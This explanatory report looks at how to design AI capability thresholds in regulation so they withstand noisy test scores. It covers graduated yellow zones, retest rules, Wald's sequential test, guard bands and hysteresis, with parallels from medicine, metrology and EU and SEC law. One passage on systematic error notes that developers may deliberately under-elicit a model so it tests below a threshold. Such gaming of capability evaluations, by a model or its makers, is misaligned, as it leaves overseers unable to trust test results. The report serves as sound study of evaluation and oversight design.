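# Graduated Zones and Hysteresis for AI Capability Thresholds

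## What a capability threshold does and why a single cutoff is fragile

An AI capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a law, or a company's own safety policy, places extra requirements on the developer of an AI model. The developer may have to guard the model against theft, add safeguards against misuse, inform a regulator or delay release. Below the threshold, the developer may use and sell the model as before. The reasoning is that a model needs costly protection once it can help with a dangerous task, but not before.

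The simplest such rule is a single cutoff, with no duties for the developer below it and full duties above it. But tests of AI models give noisy results, and near the cutoff the noise can determine which side a model falls on. Graduated zones and hysteresis are two remedies. Graduated zones add a middle range between no duties and full duties. Under hysteresis, duties end only at a lower score than the one that triggered them.

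### From a feared harm to a test score

Nobody can test directly for a future catastrophe, so a capability threshold relies on a series of substitutes. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from cybersecurity. An official deciding whether to allow the deployment of an AI system fears that it could help software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. The official narrows this fear to a specific scenario in which the attackers work at the facility. The official then identifies the ability that would make the critical difference to them, which is running malicious code and moving from one computer to the next inside the network. These insiders can already program, and they don't need to scout the target from outside. Next, the official sets the level of that ability at which standard security software would probably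 fail to notice the intrusion. Finally, a set of test tasks stands in for the ability, and a result on those tasks triggers the decision.

Any link can fail, and the last one is especially weak. Gekker and colleagues give the example of vulnerability research, the search for unknown security flaws in software. If the flaw in the test was in the model's training data, the model may simply recite a solution. If it wasn't, a model with internet access may look the flaw up. Without internet access, the test no longer resembles a real attack, because real attackers are online. Each version measures something slightly different from the ability specified in the threshold.

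They also ask that a capability threshold be easy to resolve. Experts who look at the results should agree on whether the model has exceeded it, and any debate about where to set the threshold should happen at the design stage. This is a sensible requirement. It is easy to meet when a model scores far from the threshold, but hard when the score is close.

### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

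Two other kinds of threshold are in use. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A training-compute threshold is set on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models as posing systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations.

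The three kinds of threshold differ in how closely they track what matters and how easily they can be measured. Risk is what people care about, but estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. Compute is easy to measure and to forecast early in development, but it is a poor guide to danger. Capability lies between them on both counts. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, risk thresholds as the basis for setting capability thresholds, and capability thresholds as the main trigger for action. By 2025, capability thresholds had become the most common kind in developers' safety frameworks, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

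The weakness of compute as a stand-in for capability has since become clearer. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that European law sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, while California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a note on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature had already acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that additional legislation may then be needed.

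Some writers define a capability threshold as an ability plus the safeguards that would be adequate for it, and reserve "red line" for an ability that no safeguard would make acceptable. Here, "capability threshold" means only the level of ability that triggers a duty.

### Who sets the thresholds

As of the end of 2026, developers set capability thresholds themselves in their published safety frameworks, while the best-known legal thresholds are based on compute. Legislators want a larger role. Under recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards instead of the companies. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described a proposed ballot measure under which a new public commission would define a capability threshold. *Policy can still work on short timelines*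 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports two federal proposals, a revised FRONTIER Act and a SAFE AI Act.

Capability thresholds shared between companies or between states are mainly proposals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, quotes its principle that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and objects that this amounts to no limit at all. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but points out that the measure leaves out the second stage, in which models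 learn to solve science problems and write code. Governments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul stated an intention to identify thresholds of severe risk, but an international body to set and verify them is still only an idea.

Experts would prefer that several groups set thresholds together. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 experts rated statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements, and the one that governments alone should set them scored −0.42. Having panels with members from several groups set them scored 1.08.

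### The cliff effect

Suppose a law imposes full obligations on the developer of any model that scores 50% or more on a test of 100 tasks. If one model solves 49 tasks and another solves 51, the first developer has no obligations under the law, while the second must secure its model, add safeguards, submit to inspection and perhaps postpone a lucrative release. This is the cliff effect, in which a very small change in score causes a large change in duties. The rule also treats a score of 51% the same as one of 95%, and a score of 49% the same as one of 5%.

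A single cutoff would create a cliff, or sudden jump in duties, even if the test were perfect. That jump would be right if danger also jumped at the cutoff, so that a model just below it could do no harm and a model just above it could do a lot. For many abilities, though, a gradual rise in danger seems more likely, and then two models that are almost equally dangerous face very different duties. Noise in the test makes this worse, because the two models might well swap sides of the cutoff if the testers ran the test again.

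Assessments near a threshold can be hard to reduce to a yes or a no. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy concerns AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents from November 2026 that address this threshold. In the first, a technical report on its newest model, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the second, a filing to investors one day later, it determined that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other a trend. Still, a rule with only two outcomes would have to treat the first assessment the same as a confident no.

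### Two kinds of error and two kinds of wrong decision

Random error is variation between repeated measurements. AI models usually generate answers with some randomness, so the same model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The choice of tasks adds more variation, since a different set of similar tasks would give a slightly different score. Testers can reduce random error by averaging over more runs and more tasks.

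Systematic error is a bias that all repetitions of a test share, so averaging does not reduce it. Its most important source in AI testing is weak elicitation. Elicitation is the effort to make a model show what it can do, using prompts, tools and computing time. If the testers write clumsy prompts or withhold tools that a real attacker would have, every run understates the model's ability, and a thousand runs will produce a very precise figure that is too low. Memorised answers make the model look more able than it is. The problem may be growing, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an assessment from the evaluation group METR, that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. The bias may also be deliberate. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed agreed strongly (1.44) that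 companies may play down risks to stay within a threshold, and testing a model half-heartedly is one way to do so.

Either kind of error can cause a false alarm or a miss. A false alarm is a decision to treat a model as above the threshold when its true ability is below it, and a miss is the reverse. One can think of true ability as the model's average score over endless runs of an unbiased test. In the example, the model that scored 51% might have a true level of 48%, and its developer would then bear the full obligations through bad luck. The model that scored 49% might have a true level of 52%, and its developer would then avoid them.

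A miss can leave a dangerous model without safeguards. The harms of a false alarm are easier to overlook. Gekker and colleagues mention the benefits lost when a developer must restrict a model unnecessarily, and a loss of trust in the test, which leads people to discount its warning when a real danger appears later. A regulator with a single cutoff can only trade one mistake for the other. Lowering the cutoff to 45% would miss fewer dangerous models but raise more false alarms, and raising it to 55% would do the reverse. To reduce both mistakes at once, the regulator needs better information, and a single cutoff includes no step for obtaining it.

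### A yellow zone, a retest and hysteresis

The alternative to a single cutoff has three parts, the first of which is a yellow zone. In the example, the regulator might declare scores below 45% green, with no added duty, scores from 45% to 55% yellow, and scores above 55% red, with full obligations. The 49% and 51% models are then both yellow, so the law treats them alike. The zone splits the cliff into two smaller steps, so models at 44% and 46% still face different treatment. The size of each step depends on the interim duties, meaning what a developer must do while its model's score is in the yellow zone. Nearly the whole cliff moves up to 55% if these duties are trivial, or down to 45% if they are almost as heavy as the full obligations.

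The second part is a retest rule. After a yellow score, the developer or an outside tester must measure again before anyone decides. The retest provides information that a single cutoff lacks, and it focuses the extra effort on models for which it could change the decision. A model at 10% or 90% doesn't need a retest to address random error. More runs and fresh tasks reduce random error but not systematic error, so a retest meant to catch weak elicitation has to differ from the first test, with better tools, more computing time or different testers. The rule must also set in advance how to combine the results, or a developer could repeat the test until it got a lucky score. Finally, the rule needs to assign the burden of proof in case the result is still unclear after the retest.

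Hysteresis, the third part, keeps obligations from repeatedly starting and stopping when scores fluctuate around a boundary. Suppose that successive versions of a model score 56%, 54%, 57% and 53%. With a single boundary at 55%, the full obligations begin, lapse, begin again and lapse again, although the model's ability may hardly have changed. A rule with hysteresis has an entry boundary, the score at which obligations begin, and a lower exit boundary, the score at which they may end. With entry at 55% and exit at 45%, the obligations begin with the first version and continue through all four. Two models that both score 50% may then have different obligations, because only one has previously scored above 55%. Hysteresis makes obligations more stable and reduces misses, but it adds some false alarms, because a developer whose model has actually become less capable may keep its obligations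 for longer than it should.

A regulator could adopt these parts separately. It could impose duties at one score and lift them at a lower one, with no yellow zone. It could require a retest of every model within a few points of a single cutoff, without imposing duties in the meantime. It could also supervise models in a middle zone more closely without requiring a second test. Koessler and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry as an example of a gap between two limits. There, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. That gap grades the risk itself and would make sense even if engineers could measure the risk exactly, whereas a yellow zone around an AI test score exists chiefly because the measurement is uncertain.

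Respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey wanted thresholds to account for uncertainty (1.38), agreed that the limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate (1.21), and favoured several tiers of capability threshold (0.90). These answers support gradation and taking noise seriously. They support the scheme described here less strongly, because each of several tiers can still have a sharp cutoff, and the survey did not cover hysteresis.

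The compute cutoffs in European, Californian and New York law are single figures. Some AI law may already combine a yellow zone, a retest rule and hysteresis, but no example has been established, so the case for combining them has to rest on statistical theory, precedents from other fields and AI rules that contain one or two of the parts.

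## The statistics of cutoffs, middle zones and retests

Statisticians can calculate how often a single cutoff misclassifies a model, how wide a yellow zone must be, and when a retest is worthwhile. For example, a law might set a cutoff of 50% on a test of 200 independent pass-or-fail tasks and impose the full obligations on the developer of any model that solves 100 or more.

### How often a single cutoff errs

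Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible tasks. A model's true rate is the share of the whole pool that it would solve, and its score on the test is an estimate of that rate. The standard error gives the typical size of the gap between the two. For tasks with only two outcomes it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

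where p is the pass rate and n the number of tasks. With p at 0.5 and n at 200, the standard error is 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points.

Over many tests, the scores of a model with a true rate of 48% form a bell curve around 48%. The 50% cutoff is only two points away, a little over half a standard error, so the model reaches it by luck about 31% of the time, which is a false alarm. A model with a true rate of 52% scores below 50% about 26% of the time, which is a miss. These two error rates differ slightly because a score of exactly 50% counts as crossing. Errors become rare further from the cutoff, and a model with a true rate of 40% crosses it well under 1% of the time.

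*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for calculating this uncertainty, says researchers have largely treated test results as fixed measurements and published them without error bars. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) give a small example of noise at a cutoff in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*. They had two OpenAI models rate the same 572 CVs seven times each, and turned each rating into "fit" or "not fit" for a job. One model gave a verdict other than its usual one for that CV in 5.6% of cases, and the other did so in 1.7%. The models were used to measure the CVs and were not being tested themselves, but the example still shows that the same input can fall on different sides of a cutoff.

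### Where to put the edges of the yellow zone

A regulator can place the edges of the yellow zone a fixed number of standard errors from the cutoff. A common choice is 1.645, because 5% of a bell curve lies beyond that distance on each side of its centre. In the example, 1.645 standard errors is 5.8 percentage points, so the yellow zone runs from about 44% to about 56%. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% then has a 90% chance of a yellow result and a 5% chance each of a green or red one.

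Immediate mistakes become rare. The 52% model now gets a green result about 1.4% of the time, down from 26% with the single cutoff, and the 48% model gets a red result just as rarely. But each lands in the yellow zone on about 84% of tests, compared with 11% for a model with a true rate of 60%. Bank supervisors published a table of such error rates for the zones they apply to banks' risk models.

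Some AI evaluators already give three verdicts. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for checking medical AI systems that returns pass, fail or inconclusive, depending on where a 95% confidence interval lies relative to a limit. The method returned inconclusive verdicts on one American health survey with 4,096 participants. The paper attaches no legal duties to an inconclusive verdict, so it supports the statistics of a yellow zone but offers no evidence about using one in regulation.

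For a cutoff of 50%, the full width of the zone is 1.645/√n, or about 12 points with 200 tasks. Because the width depends on the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many tasks. If the tester gives a yellow model 600 more tasks and pools all 800 results, the standard error falls to 1.8 points and the zone narrows to between 47% and 53%. Narrowing the zone to two points would take about 6,800 tasks. Adding tasks never shrinks the zone to zero, so some models will remain too close to the cutoff to classify.

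The second test also adds a second chance of error. A model at exactly 50% has a 5% chance of a red result on the first 200 tasks, but about a 9% chance once the second test is included. To hold the total to 5%, a regulator must set the edges somewhat further apart.

### Related tasks and repeated runs

The formula assumes that success on one task does not predict success on another. Many tests violate this assumption, for instance because they include several questions about the same passage. Miller recommends a "clustered" standard error, which accounts for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. The clustered error was 1.9 times the simple one on a mathematics test that repeats the same questions in several languages, but only 1.1 times on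 another reading test.

Correlated results can widen a yellow zone considerably. If tasks come in groups of m, and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose the 200 tasks consist of five tasks in each of 40 simulated computer networks, and results within a network have a correlation of 0.5. The variance triples, the standard error rises to 6.1 points and the zone widens to between 40% and 60%. The test is now only as precise as one with 67 independent tasks. A regulator who used the simple formula would keep the edges at 44% and 56% and make far more errors than intended.

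Running the same tasks again narrows the zone less than adding new ones. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part due to which tasks are in the test and a part due to randomness in the model's answers. More runs per task shrink only the second part. In his worked example, where the model's chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two runs per task cut the variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs cuts it by more than two thirds. Under the same assumption, four runs on each of the 200 tasks give a zone from about 46% to 54%, while one run on each of 800 tasks gives a zone from about 47% to 53%. If a regulator cared only about those 200 tasks, the choice of tasks would add no error and repeated runs would be enough. But capability thresholds are rarely limited to specific tasks, since the tasks stand in for a broader ability.

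Miller advises against trying to reduce random error by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of getting them right are spread evenly from one third to certainty. At normal temperature its expected score is 67%. At zero temperature it always gives its most likely answer, which would raise the expected score to 75% and so replace random error with a bias.

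### When a third action is best

So far the zone edges have rested on a convention about error rates. Decision theory derives them from costs. Suppose the regulator can clear a model, impose full obligations or order a retest. A miss costs L, a false alarm costs c, and a retest costs r and always gives the right answer. Let q be the probability that the model is dangerous, meaning that its true ability is above the threshold. The expected losses are:

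- clear the model: qL
- impose full obligations: (1 − q)c
- retest: r

With only the first two actions available, the regulator should impose obligations when qL exceeds (1 − q)c, that is, when q is above c/(L + c). If L is 100 and c is 10, this cutoff is 10/110, or about 0.09. The regulator should then impose obligations even on some models that are probably safe, because a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

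A retest with a loss of r = 2 adds a third option. It beats clearing the model when r is less than qL, which means q is above r/L, or 0.02. It beats full obligations when r is less than (1 − q)c, which means q is below 1 − r/c, or 0.80. The retest is therefore the best choice when q is between 0.02 and 0.80. The gain is largest at the old cutoff of 0.09, where clearing the model and imposing full obligations each have an expected loss of about 9. If the loss from retesting were more than about 9, a retest would never be worth ordering, and a single cutoff would be the best rule.

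Doctors face the same choice. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two probabilities of disease, one below which a doctor should withhold treatment and one above which the doctor should treat without further tests. The test is worth doing only when the patient's probability of disease falls between the two. In an example from a medical text published by the National Academies Press, an abnormal exercise test puts the probability of disease at 0.98 and a normal one puts it at 0.76. A doctor who would treat at 0.76 would treat after either result, so the test would not change the decision.

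To turn these probabilities into scores, the regulator has to assume something about the model's true rate before the test. If every rate seemed equally likely beforehand, a score of about 43% on the 200 tasks would correspond to a 0.02 probability of danger, and a score of 53% to 0.80. On these assumptions, the yellow zone should run from 43% to 53%, with more of it below the cutoff than above. The conventional symmetrical zone, from 44% to 56%, corresponds to probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. It is the best choice only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and a retest is a twentieth as bad as either. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) presents the rule for equally bad errors as Chow's rule. Few people would call a missed dangerous model and an unnecessary safeguard equally bad, so the conventional zone is probably too high for a severe danger.

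A retest also takes time, during which a dangerous model may be in use. Suppose the loss from this exposure is a tenth of the loss from a full miss. The expected loss from a retest is then 2 + 10q, and the upper edge falls from 0.80 to 0.40. Interim duties that prevent the exposure would raise the edge again, though any burden they impose would also have to be counted.

### A retest that can be wrong

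Real retests make mistakes. Let a be the share of dangerous models that the retest flags (its sensitivity) and b the share of safe models that it clears (its specificity). A regulator who orders the retest and follows its result then expects to lose

r + q(1 − a)L + (1 − q)(1 − b)c

Comparing this with the losses from the other two actions gives new edges for the zone:

- lower edge: (r + (1 − b)c) / (aL + (1 − b)c)
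- upper edge: (bc − r) / (bc + (1 − a)L)

de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give equivalent formulas for tuberculosis without the cost of the test, though they note that a costly or harmful test is worth doing over a smaller range. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, include that harm, which for a prostate biopsy can mean bleeding and infection.

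With the same costs as before and a retest that is right 90% of the time for both dangerous and safe models, the range shrinks from 0.02–0.80 to about 0.03–0.37. The upper edge falls much further because the retest now clears one dangerous model in ten, and the expected harm from that error is high when the model is already strongly suspected of being dangerous. In scores, the zone runs from roughly 43% to 49%, entirely below the cutoff, so a regulator with these costs should impose obligations at once on a model that scores 50%. If the retest is right only 60% of the time, the zone disappears.

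These figures probably understate the value of retesting. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, points out that many tests give a graded result, and that the best cutoff between positive and negative depends on how likely the disease seemed before the test. A calculation that uses one fixed sensitivity and specificity therefore leads to too few tests. A regulator could also adjust the cutoff, requiring a lower retest score before clearing a model that already looked dangerous.

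The formulas still require people to judge L and c, and their judgements may differ widely. de Rooij and colleagues calculated from death and illness that doctors should treat suspected tuberculosis once its probability reaches around 2–3%, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. The range of probabilities in which testing is the best choice also depends on the stakes. For hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, one South African study implied testing between 8% and 97% for stable patients, but between 0.08% and 23% for unstable ones. Above 23%, it was better to treat unstable patients at once because a false negative was so dangerous. It is not known whether AI regulators would show a similar gap between calculation and intuition, but the comparison is a reason to state the assumed values of L and c openly.

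### How to combine several results

Suppose the 48% and 52% models each take three tests of 200 fresh tasks. The table gives the chance of a wrong decision under several rules.

| Rule | 48% model gets full obligations (false alarm) | 52% model escapes them (miss) |
|---|---|---|
| One test only | 31% | 26% |
| Clear the model if any of three scores is below 50% | 3% | 60% |
| Clear it only if all three are below 50% | 67% | 2% |
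| Go by the majority of the three | 23% | 17% |
| Pool all 600 tasks into one score | 17% | 15% |

Pooling scores produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single test or a majority vote. A majority vote discards how far each score was from the cutoff. Scores of 49%, 49% and 58% would clear a model by majority, although their average of 52% is above the cutoff.

Clearing a model on any one low score is the most dangerous of these rules for the public, because more testing makes a miss more likely. With ten attempts, the 52% model would be cleared about 95% of the time, and even a model with a true rate of 55% would be cleared about half the time. A developer could get the same result under a rule that nominally allows one test by running ten in private and reporting only the lowest score. A pooling rule therefore works only if the developer has to report every test.

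Double-sampling plans in factory inspection have the same structure as a yellow zone with a pooled retest. As SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans* describes them, the inspector counts the defective items in a first sample from a batch, accepts the batch if the count is low, and rejects it if the count is high. If the count falls in between, the inspector takes a second sample with its own limits for acceptance and rejection, usually applied to the total from both samples. Dodge and Romig worked out such plans in 1929, according to Armitage in *Sequential Analysis*.

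### Wald's sequential test

A tester does not have to fix the size of the retest in advance. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for testing military equipment without a fixed sample size. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes the procedure. The investigator chooses the acceptable risk of each kind of wrong decision, then checks the evidence after every observation and stops when it is strong enough for one of the two actions.

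The method needs two specific hypotheses. Suppose the safe hypothesis is a true success rate of 45% and the dangerous one is a true success rate of 55%, with a 5% risk of error on each side. After each task, the tester calculates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far under the dangerous hypothesis divided by their probability under the safe one. The tester stops with a red verdict when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, and with a green verdict when it falls to 1/19. Each solved task multiplies the ratio by 55/45, and each failed task divides it by the same number, so the verdict is red once the model has solved 15 more tasks than it has failed, and green once it has failed 15 more than it has solved.

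This sequential test takes about 136 tasks on average if the model's true rate is 45% or 55%, and about 75 if it is 60%. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 270. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average when either hypothesis is true, as Armitage reports.

The guarantee is weaker for models between 45% and 55%. A model at 52% takes about 200 tasks on average and still gets a green verdict about 23% of the time, hardly better than the 26% under the single cutoff with 200 tasks. The method saves effort mainly on clear cases. The regulator has to either tolerate errors in the middle range or choose closer hypotheses and run longer tests.

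The length of the test also varies widely. A model at exactly 50% needs 225 tasks on average, but about one time in twenty it needs more than 600. Wald suggested stopping after some large number of tasks and making the more appropriate decision at that point, though a low limit changes the error rates. Armitage adds that the method suits only observations that arrive quickly, as results from automated coding tasks do. A trial of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory may take months, so a few large batches would be more practical.

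### Guard bands and the burden of proof

Engineers who check products against legal limits have a standard way to decide who bears the risk of measurement error. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), the International Organization of Legal Metrology's republication of the international guide JCGM 106, describes it. Under "simple acceptance", or shared risk, an inspector compares the measured value directly with the limit. When the value is very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can reach 50%. One way to keep this risk tolerable is to require a precise instrument. One such rule for verifying measuring instruments caps the uncertainty (twice the standard error) at a third of the maximum permitted error.

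Alternatively, the inspector can separate the acceptance limit from the legal limit by a gap called a guard band, whose direction determines who benefits. In "guarded acceptance", the product must be inside the legal limit by a clear margin. A common margin is twice the standard error, which keeps the probability that an accepted item breaks a given limit at or below 2.3%. In "guarded rejection", the inspector acts only on a clear breach. In the guide's example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar gun has a standard error of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only if the radar reads about 107 km/h or more.

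For the AI test, guarded acceptance at the lower edge of the yellow zone would free a developer from obligations only if its model scored below 44%. The 52% model would then escape obligations only 1.4% of the time, but the 48% model would carry full obligations 86% of the time. Under guarded rejection, which would impose full obligations only above 56%, the 52% model would escape them 86% of the time and the 48% model would carry them 1.4% of the time. A guard band puts the burden of proof on one side and, like moving a single cutoff, reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. The yellow zone consists of both guard bands. The direction of the band matters even more when two parties, such as a developer and a regulator, test the same model and get different results.

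The guide also has an example that is close to a yellow zone. The steroid nandrolone occurs naturally in some farm animals, so the law sets a limit of 2.00 micrograms per litre instead of banning any trace. The laboratory in the example treats a sample as suspect from 2.37 micrograms, when it is 95% sure that the sample is over the limit, and then runs a confirmation procedure. It does not follow up a sample at 2.2 micrograms, so the whole guard band favours the farmer.

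### Errors that retesting leaves in place

All these calculations concern random error. OIML's guide assumes that the person measuring has already corrected for every significant systematic effect they know of. The nandrolone laboratory could check for such an effect by adding a known amount of the steroid to clean samples and seeing whether it measured that amount. AI testers have no equally simple way to check whether they have drawn out everything a model can do.

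Suppose a model's true rate is 56%, but weak elicitation lowers its scores by eight points, to an average of 48%. It then scores below the 50% cutoff 69% of the time with 200 tasks, 83% with 600 and 99.8% with 5,000, so more testing makes the wrong answer nearly certain. Wald's test would also tend towards a green verdict, because it uses the same biased results. The regulator could lower the cutoff by eight points to compensate, but would first need an estimate of the bias from another source.

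## Different boundaries for imposing and lifting obligations (hysteresis)

A yellow zone and a retest help a regulator classify a model once. But testers will measure models repeatedly, because developers update them and test methods improve. Hysteresis keeps random error from switching obligations on and off from one test to the next.

### From thermostats to legal duties

A thermostat set to 20 °C would switch the heating on and off constantly if it reacted every time the temperature crossed 20 °C. Manufacturers therefore build in a gap between the switching points. The heating might come on when the room cools to 19 °C and go off when it warms to 21 °C. At 20 °C the heating may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last.

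The Schmitt trigger, an electronic circuit, treats a noisy voltage in the same way. Its output goes high when the input rises above an upper limit and low when the input falls below a lower one. Between the limits the output keeps its last value, so a fluctuation smaller than the gap has no effect. The circuit is a closer parallel to a capability threshold than the thermostat, because a boiler changes the temperature the thermostat measures, whereas obligations on a developer do not change what its model can do.

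In a capability rule, the entry boundary is higher than the exit boundary, and a score between them does not change the developer's status.

The two boundaries can be the edges of a yellow zone. A developer that scores inside the zone would then take on interim duties and be retested if it has no obligations yet, and would see no change if it already has them.

### How often status changes

Suppose the testers draw fresh tasks each time they run the 200-task test with the 50% cutoff. If a model's true success rate is exactly 50%, each score is about equally likely to fall on either side of the cutoff, whatever the previous score was. The obligations therefore start or stop at half of all tests on average, which is twice a year with quarterly testing.

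If the entry and exit boundaries are at the edges of the conventional yellow zone, 1.645 standard errors either side of the cutoff, obligations begin at about 56% and end at about 44%. Each test then has only about a one-in-twenty chance of reversing the developer's status, which with quarterly testing means about one reversal every five years on average. The chance of no change in ten tests rises from one in a thousand to about 60%.

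The drawback is that obligations begin later for models whose true rate is above the cutoff. With the single cutoff, a model with a true rate of 52% triggers the obligations on the first test 74% of the time. With an entry boundary of 56%, it does so only 14% of the time, and on average the obligations begin at about the seventh test, which is a year and a half after the first if testing is quarterly. Models further above the cutoff are much less affected. A model with a true rate of 60% still has an 89% chance of triggering the obligations on the first test.

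Over a long series of tests, hysteresis makes up for its slow start. Once the 52% model has triggered the obligations, each test has only a 1.4% chance of ending them. In the long run, its developer is under the obligations 91% of the time, compared with 74% under the single cutoff. But hysteresis overtakes the single cutoff only at about the tenth test, and a new model may replace the old one before then. If the model has not changed, pooling is better still, since ten pooled tests would put the 52% model on the correct side of the cutoff about 96% of the time. Hysteresis is more useful when successive versions differ somewhat, so that old results are still informative but no longer describe the current model exactly.

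A regulator that fears misses more than false alarms can keep the gap and move both boundaries down. With entry at 50% and exit at about 38%, the 52% model comes under the obligations as quickly as it does with the single cutoff, and then almost never leaves them. The burden falls on developers of safe models. A model with a true rate of 48% has a 31% chance of triggering the obligations at each test, and afterwards only about a 0.3% chance per test of ending them. Entry and exit are now equally likely for a model at 44%, the midpoint between the boundaries, so the precautionary rule is in effect a lower threshold with hysteresis around it.

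### Waiting periods in company and platform law

Some laws get a similar effect by requiring a change to last. The European Union's Accounting Directive of 2013 sets lighter requirements for small companies. In the original text, a company counted as small if it stayed within at least two of three limits: a balance sheet of €4 million, a turnover of €8 million and an average of 50 employees. Under Article 3(10), crossing the limits in either direction affects a company's reliefs only if the company stays across them for two consecutive financial years.

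The table applies such a rule to the AI test and compares it with the alternatives. The figures are average numbers of tests.

| Rule | Between changes of status (true rate 50%) | Until obligations begin (true rate 52%) | Until obligations begin (true rate 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Two results in a row across the cutoff | 6 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Boundaries one standard error either side | 6 | 3 | 1.0 |
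| Boundaries 1.645 standard errors either side | 20 | 7 | 1.1 |

Requiring two results in a row gives about as much stability as setting boundaries one standard error either side of the cutoff. But it always delays obligations until a second test, even for a model that is clearly over the cutoff at 60%, whereas separate boundaries would hardly delay them. Keeping a company on light accounting rules for a year after it has plainly outgrown them does limited harm, but the same delay for a plainly dangerous model could do a great deal of harm.

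The EU's Digital Services Act avoids this problem by requiring a waiting period only for exit. Under Article 33, the European Commission designates an online platform as "very large" once it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The platform must then assess and reduce the risks it poses to society. The Commission ends the designation only if the platform stays below 45 million for an uninterrupted year. The extra duties start or stop four months after the Commission notifies the company of its decision.

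Platforms publish their user numbers at least every six months, as an average over the previous six months. Suppose that a platform's true number is exactly 45 million, that noise makes each count equally likely to fall above or below it, and that two consecutive low counts complete the one-year waiting period. The platform would take two counts on average to gain very large status and six to lose it, so it would have that status about three quarters of the time. The waiting period makes duties more likely to stay in place, much as lowering both boundaries does.

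By November 2025 the Commission had ended only one of the 25 designations it had made, that of the pornography site Stripchat, according to the European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission opens investigations to safeguard minors from pornographic content under the DSA* explains that Stripchat asked to leave, and that the Commission found its user numbers had been too low for a full year. The rule also matters to other services near the threshold, because one slightly lower count would not release them from their obligations. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* lists Roblox at 46.6 million and the pornography site XNXX at exactly 45 million.

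American securities law uses different boundaries for imposing and lifting some obligations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) places the heaviest reporting duties on "large accelerated filers". A company enters this class when outside investors hold shares worth at least $700 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Streamlined Filer Status Categories*. It can leave only when that value falls below $560 million, a limit the SEC raised from $500 million in 2020. The next class down has boundaries of $75 million and $60 million. In both cases, the exit boundary is now 80% of the entry boundary.

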